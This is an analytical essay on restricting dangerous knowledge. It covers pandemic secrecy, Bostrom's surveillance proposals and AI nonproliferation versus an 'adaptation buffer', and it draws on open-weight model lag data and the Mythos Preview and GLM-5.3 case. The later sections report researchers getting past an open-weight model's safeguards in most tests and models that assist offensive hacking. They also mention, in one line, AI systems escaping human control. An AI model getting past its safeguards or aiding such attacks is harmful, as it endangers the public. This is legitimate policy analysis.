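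SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, lists studies from 2024 and 2025 on sampling indoor air and on how best to detect a pandemic that spreads without obvious symptoms. These are useful preparation, but a worldwide warning system would be a much larger undertaking. As far as anyone knows, no country has stockpiled the respirators for all its essential workers or installed the lamps in most of its public buildings. Most of the defence has yet to be built, and nearly half the time has passed if Esvelt's ten-year forecast was right.

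### Whether people use the time

People may fail to use protection that already exists. Sandberg notes that the American military was slow to start using the coded locks on nuclear weapons, even after they became mandatory, because officers resented them. The codes may even have been all zeros. He concludes that people should build safety in from the start, because they often make little use of it when they add it later.

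A restriction can itself encourage this kind of neglect, because a danger few people know about attracts little money or political attention. By contrast, everyone could read about the threat quantum computers pose to encryption, and companies could compete to develop quantum-resistant encryption. Esvelt's solution is to publicize the general danger and withhold the details, so that governments know they need respirators without anyone learning which virus to fear. This should work when the general idea is already familiar, as with pandemics, but it is much harder when the idea itself is the secret, as in Bostrom's story about easy nuclear weapons.

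### Whether defenders need the secret

Secrecy can cancel its own benefit by slowing defenders down, and how much it slows them depends on what they need to know. A software company can't fix a flaw without knowing what it is, so whoever finds it has to tell the company but not the public. Cryptographers need as many people as possible to attack their methods, which favours publishing the designs and most of the attacks. Respirator designers don't need to know about any particular virus, so keeping its details secret doesn't slow them down.

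Vaccines are the difficult case because a vaccine usually has to match its virus, so researchers look for dangerous animal viruses in the hope of preparing for the next pandemic. Esvelt replies that nature contains over a hundred times as many viruses capable of causing a pandemic as there are severe natural pandemics in a typical century. Any one virus therefore has less than a 1 percent chance per century of causing a severe pandemic naturally, or less than one in 10,000 a year. If publishing a virus's identity creates a 1 percent chance per year that someone will release it deliberately, publication adds at least a hundred times as much risk as the research would remove by making a natural outbreak of that virus impossible.

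The argument depends heavily on the 1 percent figure, which is Esvelt's guess. If the chance of a deliberate release were below one in 10,000 a year, identifying the virus might do more good than harm. Identifying it might also do more good than he assumes if a vaccine against one virus protected people from its relatives. But his estimates of the two risks are so far apart that he could be wrong by a factor of ten and still be right to withhold the information.

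He would spend the money on responding faster to outbreaks instead. Laboratories in regions where animal viruses often infect people would sequence a new virus within a day of detecting an epidemic. Within ten days, they would produce 100,000 tests and 100,000 doses of a trial vaccine. The laboratories would get the information they need from the outbreak itself, so they wouldn't need a public list of dangerous viruses beforehand.

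### When attack stays easier than defence

Some vulnerabilities may never close. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos gives several reasons to doubt the objection that a civilization would surely find a defence against any weapon within thousands of years.

New methods of attack may keep appearing. If biology allows a million attacks and each takes a year to counter, a civilization could remain vulnerable for a million years even though no single danger lasts long. Suppose each new method exposes people for a year at a hazard rate of 1 percent per year. After a hundred such methods in a row, the chance that at least one has caused a catastrophe is 63 percent. Halving the time it takes to counter each one lowers this to 39 percent. But if the series never ends and the exposure never gets shorter, a catastrophe is certain eventually.

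This reasoning assumes that each attack needs its own defence. Vaccines often work that way, but respirators, clean air and early warning protect against many pathogens at once, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Sotos mentions an argument by Cooper, who starts from the theorem that no program can detect every possible computer virus and infers that no medical treatment could stop every possible infection. Even if the comparison holds, an air filter can remove particles without having to identify them.

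Sotos's more practical reasons are harder to answer. Once a defence has been invented, people still have to detect an attack, manufacture enough of the remedy, perhaps billions of doses, and distribute it before the infection takes hold. Leaders have to decide in time to use it, and an attacker could target their decision-making. An attack might also succeed without killing most people, if it stopped the services that a dense population relies on. Esvelt's plan deals with several of these problems by putting the equipment in place beforehand and protecting essential workers first, but governments would still have to pay for years of preparation against something that might not happen.

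Finally, Sotos suggests that some defences may be impossible in principle. For example, all known living things change how their genes work in response to their surroundings, and no medicine could remove that ability without destroying something essential to life. If an attack directly exploited that ability, there might never be a medical defence. Sotos acknowledges that this is speculative, but nobody can rule it out.

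Even so, he thinks that developing defences is a straightforward, though difficult, way to lower the number of people able to end civilization. He also proposes comparing how long a defence would take to build with how soon the risk becomes serious. If 10,000 people had the ability and each had a one in ten million chance per year of using it, the total risk would reach 1 percent after about ten years. Work on a defence that takes 20 years to build should start long before the danger appears.

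Bostrom accepts that differential technological development can't by itself solve a vulnerability that lasts, either because protection is much harder to develop than the weapon or because attackers keep the advantage even when technology can advance no further. Delay would then be useful mainly for building the policing and international institutions that might stop people from attacking at all. He imagines an extreme form of policing in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 percent of the world's output. He gave the device a deliberately Orwellian name, the "freedom tag", as a reminder of how a government could abuse it. He adds that in some scenarios such a system would have to be running before anyone made the dangerous discovery, because setting it up afterwards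 would take too long.

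## What restriction costs and who decides

Extra time can be valuable without being valuable enough to justify a restriction. A restriction that keeps knowledge from a few dangerous people usually also keeps it from many harmless ones, some of whom would have used it to treat diseases or build defences. Somebody also has to choose what to withhold, and whoever chooses can be mistaken or dishonest. Premise 5 is that the time gained outweighs these drawbacks.

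### Lost research

Secrecy slows research because scientists can't build on work they haven't seen. Gross found this effect in the American wartime patents. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) mentions a similar complaint about nuclear power, that secrecy confined knowledge of reactors to people working on national security and to firms large enough to afford the clearances.

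Rules can also discourage work that they don't forbid. Suppose a regulator would object to two of 100 planned projects, but the scientists can only narrow those down to 20. If they drop all 20 to be safe, the rule has stopped 18 harmless projects. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it gets worse as the regulator's decisions become harder to predict.

Restriction could cause large losses in medicine. *Censoring science won't make us any safer*, an essay from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that natural disease is a likelier threat than bioterrorism. According to the essay, influenza and its complications kill 36,000 Americans a year. If a treatment would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay caused by secrecy would lead to 3,600 more deaths in the United States alone.

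Evans and his co-authors are less worried, because they would restrict only a few lines of research. They add that classified laboratories have often been productive and can attract scientists by offering good pay, good equipment and problems that nobody can work on elsewhere. This is reassuring about government laboratories with large budgets, but less so about a university group that would have to drop its project.

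### Defenders left in the dark

The CISAC essay is mainly about defence and responds to a dispute over a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu on how terrorists might poison the American milk supply. The journal of the US National Academy of Sciences delayed publishing the paper after health officials called it a "road map for terrorists". Wein and Liu wanted dairies and regulators to take precautions. The essay argues that censorship removes the pressure to do so, because companies can quietly lobby against expensive safeguards while the public doesn't know anything is wrong.

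The essay's best example of the benefits of publication is the mouse virus that Australian scientists reported in 2001. They had been looking for a way to control plagues of mice and unexpectedly produced a virus that killed even many vaccinated animals. Other laboratories began working on the problem, and in November 2003 Saint Louis University announced an effective medical defence. According to the essay, this would not have happened, or not as quickly, without publication.

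That is plausible, but the example is also worrying, because the research that followed publication involved a virus even deadlier than the Australian one, as well as a defence that worked against it. The Australians could also have told a few specialist laboratories privately, though they might not have thought of the right ones.

Even this essay accepts secrecy for nuclear weapons, because the science was difficult and useful mainly for weapons, a short monopoly was possible, and the public would have gained little from the details. It argues that microbiology is too important to medicine and industry for anyone to monopolize. To show how far the knowledge has spread, it describes a four-year-old at a museum moving a jellyfish gene into bacteria. But this example shows only that basic techniques are public, and there may still be particular dangerous results that hardly anyone knows.

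*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a more general account of when publication helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker gains little from a paper if they would have got the knowledge anyway or can't use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders' gains depend on the same factors, and also on how many more people will start looking for a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

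Software does well on all these points, since patches are quick to write and send out, and attackers might well have found the flaw themselves. Physical locks do worse. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering does worst, because a blueprint for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Biology varies, since vaccines for some viruses arrive quickly, but there is still none for HIV.

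Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper during a debate about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. Both sides borrowed ideas from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that these ideas applied to AI, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. The models of 2019 were far weaker than today's, but the point about social habits doesn't depend on any particular model.

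They also reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice, though a team that follows it alone may lose credit for the discovery without delaying its publication by much.

Their framework covers only security and leaves out economic growth, better health and the public's ability to see what scientists are doing. A paper could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

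### Mistakes, power and abuse

A mistaken decision to keep information secret is hard to correct, because the people who might notice the mistake can't see the information. Officials have issued secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act on cold fusion, vacuum technology and voice scramblers for citizens' band radio, and the CISAC essay infers that they err on the side of caution. Some of those orders may have been justified, but outsiders can't check.

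Secrecy also gives power to the people who hold the secrets. They decide who else may learn them, and they can answer critics by saying that the critics don't know the facts. Morland published his article on the hydrogen bomb partly to challenge this power.

Governments have also suppressed research for political reasons. Evans and colleagues mention that officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to suppress data on climate change in 2003, and that Stephen Harper's government in Canada restricted its scientists. None of this research would have helped anyone cause a catastrophe. But a government that can silence scientists by calling their work dangerous will be tempted to apply the word too broadly, and Evans and colleagues call such claims "a standard move in the authoritarian playbook".

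Scientists are not neutral judges either, since their careers depend on publishing and journals make money from it. In 2005 the board that advises the US government on biosecurity unanimously supported publishing a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, but the editor of *Science* said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it. Scientists may also lack the secret intelligence needed to judge how likely an attack is.

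### Weighing lives against lives

Suppose a disaster would kill 100 million people, and a restriction lowers the chance of it by 0.1 percentage points a year. The restriction then saves 100,000 lives a year on average. Suppose it also slows medical research enough to cost 10,000 lives a year. It is still clearly worthwhile, but the verdict changes quickly if the restriction does less to lower the chance:

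| Reduction in the yearly chance of disaster | Lives saved per year on average | Result if the restriction costs 10,000 lives a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 100,000 | 90,000 saved |
| 0.01 percentage points | 10,000 | No difference |
| 0.001 percentage points | 1,000 | 9,000 lost |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 100 | 9,900 lost |

We can't tell from history which row we are in. If the yearly chance of such a disaster were 0.1 percent, the chance of avoiding one for 80 years would be 92 percent. If the yearly chance were 0.001 percent, it would be 99.9 percent. Eighty years without a disaster are therefore almost as likely in the first case, where a restriction could save 100,000 lives a year, as in the second, where it could save at most 1,000.

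Restriction can also do more harm than good if it weakens defence. Suppose the disaster has a 1 percent chance per year without the restriction and 0.9 percent with it. If secrecy leaves doctors so unprepared that the disaster would kill 112 million people instead of 100 million, the average toll rises from 1 million a year to 1.008 million. In this example, the benefit disappears once the loss of preparedness adds about 11 percent to the disaster's death toll.

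This calculation makes restrictions almost too easy to justify when the disaster is very large. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, a restriction would only need to lower its yearly chance by little more than one in a million to justify causing 10,000 deaths a year. Almost anyone can claim a reduction that small, and nobody can show that they are wrong.

### Why the sum is not enough

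Evans and colleagues accept that governments should sometimes censor research. If a laboratory found an easy way to make something as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox, they think it would be perverse to let the scientists alone decide whether to publish. They worry about a regulator who bans research simply because its expected harms exceed its expected benefits.

The public will blame such a regulator if research it allowed leads to a disaster, but nobody will thank it if that research leads to a cure 20 years later. So it will tend to exaggerate the danger and undervalue the research. Suppose a restriction would save 5,000 lives a year but hold back research that would save 10,000. An agency that doubles the first figure and halves the second will conclude that the restriction saves twice as many lives as the research would.

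Evans and colleagues consider three simple corrections and find none adequate. An absolute right to publish would protect even the smallpox recipe. Giving scientific freedom extra weight would still leave scientists unsure how much weight a particular official would give it. Requiring strong evidence of danger before imposing a ban would only postpone the uncertainty, because the evidence might turn up halfway through a project.

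One proposal is to borrow instead from the law and philosophy of free speech, including the separation of powers. Courts can protect critics of a government partly because judges don't need to win the next election, and a body that reviews research should be similarly independent. The American advisory board lacks that independence, because the National Institutes of Health coordinates it, helps choose its members and also funds much of the risky research it advises on. In 2014 the agency dismissed the board's original members just as concern about accidents was growing. The agency had an interest in allowing research, so independence can guard against too little restriction as well as too much.

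Evans and colleagues would subject the most intrusive controls on research, such as suppressing results, to a test like the "strict scrutiny" that American constitutional law applies to laws restricting speech because of what it says. Under strict scrutiny, the government has to show that the restriction serves a compelling interest, that it is narrowly tailored to that interest, and that no less restrictive means would do. They would apply a milder test to less intrusive controls, which they suggest might include refusing to fund a project.

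They also want to limit what can count as a danger, drawing on a 1972 paper by the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. He compared a ban on bomb-making instructions with a ban on revolutionary propaganda. Both might prevent violence. But people who see themselves as equals able to govern themselves could reasonably accept the first, which leaves them free to make up their own minds about politics, and reject the second, which treats them as children who can't be trusted to hear an argument. Scanlon later revised his theory, but the distinction is still useful. It allows a government to suppress instructions for starting a pandemic, but not climate evidence that embarrasses it.

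These proposals make abuse harder, but someone still has to weigh the risks of publication against the harms of censorship. Everyone agrees that a pandemic would be a grave harm, so Scanlon's distinction doesn't help decide whether a particular influenza paper makes one likely enough to justify censorship. The strict test doesn't either, since whether an interest is compelling depends partly on the probability. The proposals limit the guesswork to a small number of cases and leave it to people without a stake in the answer.

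Evans and colleagues also reply to the objection that censored information leaks anyway. They argue that if research could lead to billions of deaths, even an imperfect attempt to contain it would be justified. Their argument holds if the attempt does some good, but an attempt can also do harm by drawing attention to the research, as the H5N1 dispute did.

### The price of permanent prevention

A temporary secret mainly burdens the people who know it or need it. But once an easy method of mass killing is public, preventing a catastrophe for good means stopping everyone in the world from ever using it. Bostrom argues that a general ability to do this would require policing good enough to catch anyone who starts preparing such an attack, and global governance strong enough to make every state take part. He thinks that if a single person could start a pandemic that kills billions, it would be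 unacceptable for even one state to refuse, including out of respect for its citizens' right to privacy.

Bostrom's "freedom tag", an imagined wearable surveillance device, shows what this policing might involve. An officer who received an alert could demand an explanation from the wearer, or send a drone or a police unit. People could take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors. At the price Bostrom assumes, tags for eight billion people would cost more than $1.1 trillion a year. That is over 500 times what Esvelt thinks a reliable pandemic detection system would cost.

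Money is probably not the main cost. Bostrom also discusses locking people up in advance if they seem to have more than a 1 percent chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, if one person in a million were a plotter, about 800,000 innocent people would be imprisoned worldwide.

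Bostrom concedes that such powers could protect dictators from revolt and let an intolerant majority control everyone's life. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that something better was possible. He suggests building the surveillance system but keeping most of it switched off, and designing it so that several independent parties must agree before anyone can use it. Even then, a later government might switch it on for its own purposes. He says the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason for these measures, which is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is, but he doesn't judge whether they would be desirable overall.

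*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. States caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. By the essay's figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed over 10 percent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed almost 20 percent of Cambodia's. A world state would need powerful weapons to stay in control, and it might suppress harmless technologies that threatened its position. If it had even a 0.2 percent chance per year of killing 100 million of its own subjects, it would kill an average of 200,000 people a year, twice as many as the restriction in the first example saves.

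Effective Altruism Forum commenters on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* object that Bostrom analyses surveillance more than he recommends it. They also reject the essay's suggestion that vaccines or protective equipment could replace surveillance, because Bostrom is discussing technologies that would devastate civilization by default and so has already assumed that ordinary protection fails. This reading is fair, but it limits his argument, because nobody can know in advance that protection will fail, and a government would have to build the surveillance system before finding out.

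In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) takes the danger seriously but doubts that any benefit would justify the surveillance because, as he puts it, "the bad news is you now live under Big Brother". He asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have now. He is encouraged that existing systems are badly designed, most with little outside oversight, because that leaves obvious improvements to try. But he offers no design, and he is uneasy that technological solutions of every kind shift power to the people who understand the technology.

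### Whether repression creates attackers

Surveillance might also increase the number of people who want to destroy civilization. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković criticizes treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of it, and names the effect after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. After seeing Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, she comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance becomes oppressive, oppression produces more would-be destroyers, and governments respond with more surveillance.

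A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković gives no estimate of the effect's size. It would have to be very large to cancel the benefit of effective surveillance. If a system stopped 90 percent of attackers, repression would have to increase their number tenfold. Bostrom's estimate about the residual also suggests that the effect on risk would be small. If halving the residual would lower the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, doubling it should not raise the risk by much more.

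The effect could matter more when only a few specialists are able to cause a catastrophe, because the risk is then roughly proportional to the number of them who want to. Ye, for example, is a scientist at a secret military base. A government that treated its virologists as suspects might make one of them dangerous, and that person would already have the restricted knowledge. Even people who think mass surveillance is a remote prospect therefore have a reason to keep vetting fair and limited.

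As an alternative, Ćirković proposes identifying dangerous technologies before anyone invents them. Researchers would use methods such as expert surveys, patent analysis and computer models to map possible technologies and how they depend on each other, like the "tech trees" in strategy games. Society could then steer away from the dangerous branches. He compares this to the way a good car mechanic knows which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail, without knowing every detail of every part. He describes his proposals as additions to Bostrom's, not criticisms of them.

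Restriction would be much less burdensome if governments could tell which technologies are catastrophically dangerous, because they could leave everything else alone. The warning about mirror bacteria is a small example of how this could work. But nobody has seen a civilization destroyed by its own inventions, so there are no past cases to learn from. Predictions would be least reliable for technologies that depend on undiscovered science.

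The map would also be dangerous, because a list of the easiest ways to destroy civilization would be a severe attention hazard. Bostrom notes that assessing risks can itself create information hazards. Somebody would have to decide who could see the map, which would bring back all the problems of secrecy. Mapmakers could reduce the danger by publishing only broad areas of concern.

### What a defensible restriction looks like

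Restrictions with a narrow scope have the most support. Evans and colleagues require narrow scope in their strict test, and even *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts that modest oversight of a few risky technologies could do some good. The paper warns that a broad rule may also hold back the remedy for a danger, and that hostile governments will ignore a rule that peaceful companies obey. To keep the scope narrow, Evans and colleagues favour rules based on biological function over lists of named organisms. A list can include harmless work on a listed virus and miss dangerous work on an unlisted one.

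A restriction should also take the mildest form that works. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing all the ways of releasing a result, since researchers can publish an insight without the tools that make it easy to use, or share the tools only with other scientists. Although Bostrom is interested in global surveillance, he thinks it might be prudent to start with partial measures such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of key equipment. The CISAC essay favors putting the effort into vaccines, sensors and public health instead, which still work after a secret gets out. Some people in AI policy similarly prefer resilience to restriction.

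Time limits make a restriction easier to justify because they limit the harm it does if it is a mistake. Evans and colleagues point to the botulinum case, in which the discoverers withheld the sequence only until there was an antitoxin. They see this as closer to a rule about timing than to a ban on content. The H5N1 papers were a harder case because the danger had no obvious end. In such cases, requiring officials to justify the restriction again at fixed review dates could prevent some of the harm from a mistaken restriction.

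Review by outsiders is the main protection against abuse. Evans and colleagues want reviewers who don't answer to the agency that funds the research, and Nielsen wants more outside oversight of surveillance. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on the study of human extinction, warns of "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe will do more harm than good. It calls for experts to state their moral and factual assumptions openly and make their judgements more democratic. The public can decide what kinds of knowledge officials may withhold, for how long, and who checks those officials, even though it can't vote on the details of a secret.

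Every reviewer is another person who could leak the secret. If everyone is equally likely to leak, adding five reviewers to 100 people who already know raises the yearly chance of a leak by about a twentieth, which is a small added risk in exchange for catching a bad decision. If only ten people know, the same five reviewers raise it by about half. It may then be better to have one or two reviewers and choose them very carefully.

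## AI models that hold dangerous knowledge

An AI model trained on much of the world's scientific writing holds more dangerous knowledge than any one specialist. It can explain that knowledge at whatever level a user needs, and it may work out things nobody has published. Withholding a paper achieves little if a model can supply its contents to anyone who asks.

How far a developer can control access depends on who has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. If the developer keeps the weights to itself, the model is closed, and the developer can refuse dangerous requests, check users' identities and ban people who misuse the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose weights are published, then run it in private and alter it. As the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are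 Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer then permanently loses those controls, because users can remove the safeguards and pass on copies. AISI also sees benefits in open weights, because users can keep their data private and adapt the model to their own work, and some safety research needs access to the weights.

### Keeping dangerous models from rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes an unusually full case for nonproliferation, the idea that governments should treat dangerous AI much as they treat enriched uranium. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They want to keep dangerous models from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

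Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that giving everyone the same AI would help attackers more than defenders. An engineered pathogen spreads by itself, while a cure takes a long time to develop and many viruses still have none. Power and water companies often leave known software flaws unfixed for years, because they can't stop their machines or because the company that wrote the software has closed. An attacker needs to find only one such flaw. They accept that technologies that mainly help defenders should spread freely, and that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is much easier to protect.

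Their plan has three layers:

- Compute security. Governments would license sales of advanced AI chips, inspect data centres and keep track of where each chip is. Chips could also check their own location and shut down if somebody smuggled them abroad.
- Information security. Companies would guard the weights of dangerous models against theft and against employees who want to publish them.
- AI security. Models would refuse dangerous requests, and companies would check customers' identities, so that a virologist with a legitimate need could get answers that an anonymous user could not.

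The second layer has a deliberately modest aim. Hendrycks and colleagues think no American company could keep its secrets from a superpower without crippling itself, partly because so many of its researchers are Chinese nationals. They worry more about publication than about theft by China, since published weights also reach terrorists and are "irreversibly proliferated", so they propose an international agreement never to publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist. China and the United States could both want this, just as they want other countries to guard their uranium.

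No single layer has to be perfect. If each of the three independently stopped 80 percent of would-be attackers, fewer than 1 percent would get past them all. The layers aren't independent, however, because anyone who downloads an unguarded open-weight model gets past the second and third at once, and may need only a few chips to run it. The plan therefore depends heavily on nobody publishing such a model.

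Keeping dangerous models unpublished is harder when many organizations can build them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 29 organizations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. If 29 organizations each independently had a one in ten chance of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would do so is about 95 percent. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and to prevent it, an agreement between governments would have to bind every organization able to build such a model.

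### Why the same ability gets cheaper

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner agrees that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she disagrees that lasting restriction is the only way to deal with the danger.

Her objection rests on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most advanced models at any given time, which only a few companies can afford to build, while a fixed-capability target covers a particular ability, such as being able to help a beginner make smallpox. The cost of building the most advanced model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any particular ability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. Preventing terrorism requires a fixed-capability target, because a dangerous ability remains just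 as dangerous when it becomes cheap to reproduce.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better methods make AI about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $2.8 million after two years, $460,000 after three, and $77,000 after four. A group with a million dollars could afford it after a little over two and a half years.

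Estimates of the rate range from threefold to 60-fold a year, according to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), so after two years the same run might cost anything from $11 million to $28,000. One case gives some support to the slower end. Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year. These figures leave out skilled staff and failed experiments, so a terrorist group would need more than the cost of the run. But it may not need to train anything if it can download someone else's model.

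Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Barnett writes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Toner says that an ability that once needed a world-class computing centre can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, estimates the delay at a year or less.

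The comparison with uranium fails as AI becomes more efficient, because the same ability then requires less computing power. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Similarly, if AI becomes six times as efficient every year, inspectors trying to restrict a given ability have to watch computing clusters a sixth as large each year. There are many more small clusters than large ones, so the restriction becomes more intrusive and less effective.

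### A delay instead of a ban

Toner proposes using the time gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or pandemic preparedness, but gives examples for both. Governments could help power and water companies improve their security, and companies could build the newest AI abilities into defensive software before attackers have them. For pandemics, her suggestions resemble Esvelt's, but she adds vaccines that work against many viruses.

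Delaying wide access to the ability lengthens the buffer, so Toner supports keeping new models private at first and publishing equivalents only after months or years. Detecting the danger earlier also lengthens it. If tests show six months before the next generation of models is released that it will be able to write sophisticated attacks, defenders gain six months without any restrictions.

Toner adds that many advocates of nonproliferation really want something like this. When she presses them, they often turn out to expect such fast progress that a restriction would matter only briefly, and to want practical steps such as delaying open releases by a year or two. Many also worry at least as much about AI systems escaping human control, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. So to outsiders they seem to be demanding permanent surveillance. Toner thinks they would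 be more credible if they argued for what they meant.

Toner thinks Hendrycks and his co-authors are an exception and do want to prevent proliferation indefinitely. Their paper is less clear on this than she suggests. It says that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution" and gives policymakers time to make society more resilient, for example by stockpiling protective equipment. That is very close to an adaptation buffer. Their main disagreement with Toner is about how much intrusion the extra time justifies. Hendrycks and his co-authors would put controls inside chips to stop terrorists, but Toner doubts that this would work against someone with eight chips in a basement. She is more hopeful about such controls as a way for the United States and China to check each other's largest projects.

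Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. If AI advances so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Somebody might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### How long the buffer is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the release of its weights and the earlier release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a general index. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

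By 3 December the figure for Kimi had grown from 64 to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out. The earlier figure is more relevant to an adaptation buffer, since defenders had only 64 days between the appearance of that level of ability and its free release.

Other measurements give longer gaps, particularly for cybersecurity:

| Source | What it measured | How far open-weight models trailed |
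|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo at release | 175 days |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, two leading models in mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, so by its tests the buffer has been shrinking. Open-weight models may also look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a larger gap on private tests than on public ones, which developers can prepare their models for. All these figures are also measured from a closed model's public release. A company may have had the same ability in private for months before then, and if it warned defenders during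 that time, their buffer would be longer.

If the protection rate is constant, as in the earlier calculations, the value of these few months depends on the average time a defence takes to arrive.

| Average wait for a defence | Chance that it arrives within 3 months | Chance that it arrives within 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 63% | 90% |
| 1 year | 22% | 44% |
| 10 years | 2% | 6% |
| 50 years | 0.5% | 1% |

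The top row might describe a software flaw that its maker can fix quickly. The bottom rows are closer to a general defence against engineered pandemics that nobody has begun preparing. A buffer of this length is therefore useful mainly for finishing defences that people have already started.

### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

The clearest example so far of an adaptation buffer is Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, which began in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Less than five months later, according to the same paper, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks without human help.

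According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai also hesitated, presenting the model on 14 August but holding back the weights until 28 August. The company said that the model had become better at finding flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. The extra two weeks seem to have achieved little, because Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with safeguards.

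Fasano and his co-authors work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and so has an interest in this comparison. But others have found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI.

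GLM-5.3 doesn't fully match the best closed models. By Z.ai's own figures, it was slightly better than two of them at finding flaws but worse at turning a flaw into a working attack. This may help explain why Epoch AI puts it six to seven months behind, while Anthropic's account suggests less than five. The model is too large for most home computers, but an attacker could rent the hardware.

Some observers concluded too early, before GLM-5.3 appeared, that restricting Mythos Preview was pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open-weight models had closed the gap and "the genie is out of the bottle". But AISI's tests suggest that the best open-weight model that month only matched closed models from the previous November and February, before Mythos Preview brought a large jump in ability. Defenders still had about two months,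 though nobody could have known that at the time.

### Vetted access and safeguards

Anthropic now offers the same underlying model as two products, one for ordinary users and one for vetted users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. This arrangement resembles Müller's "select few", except that the members are organizations and a private company chooses them.

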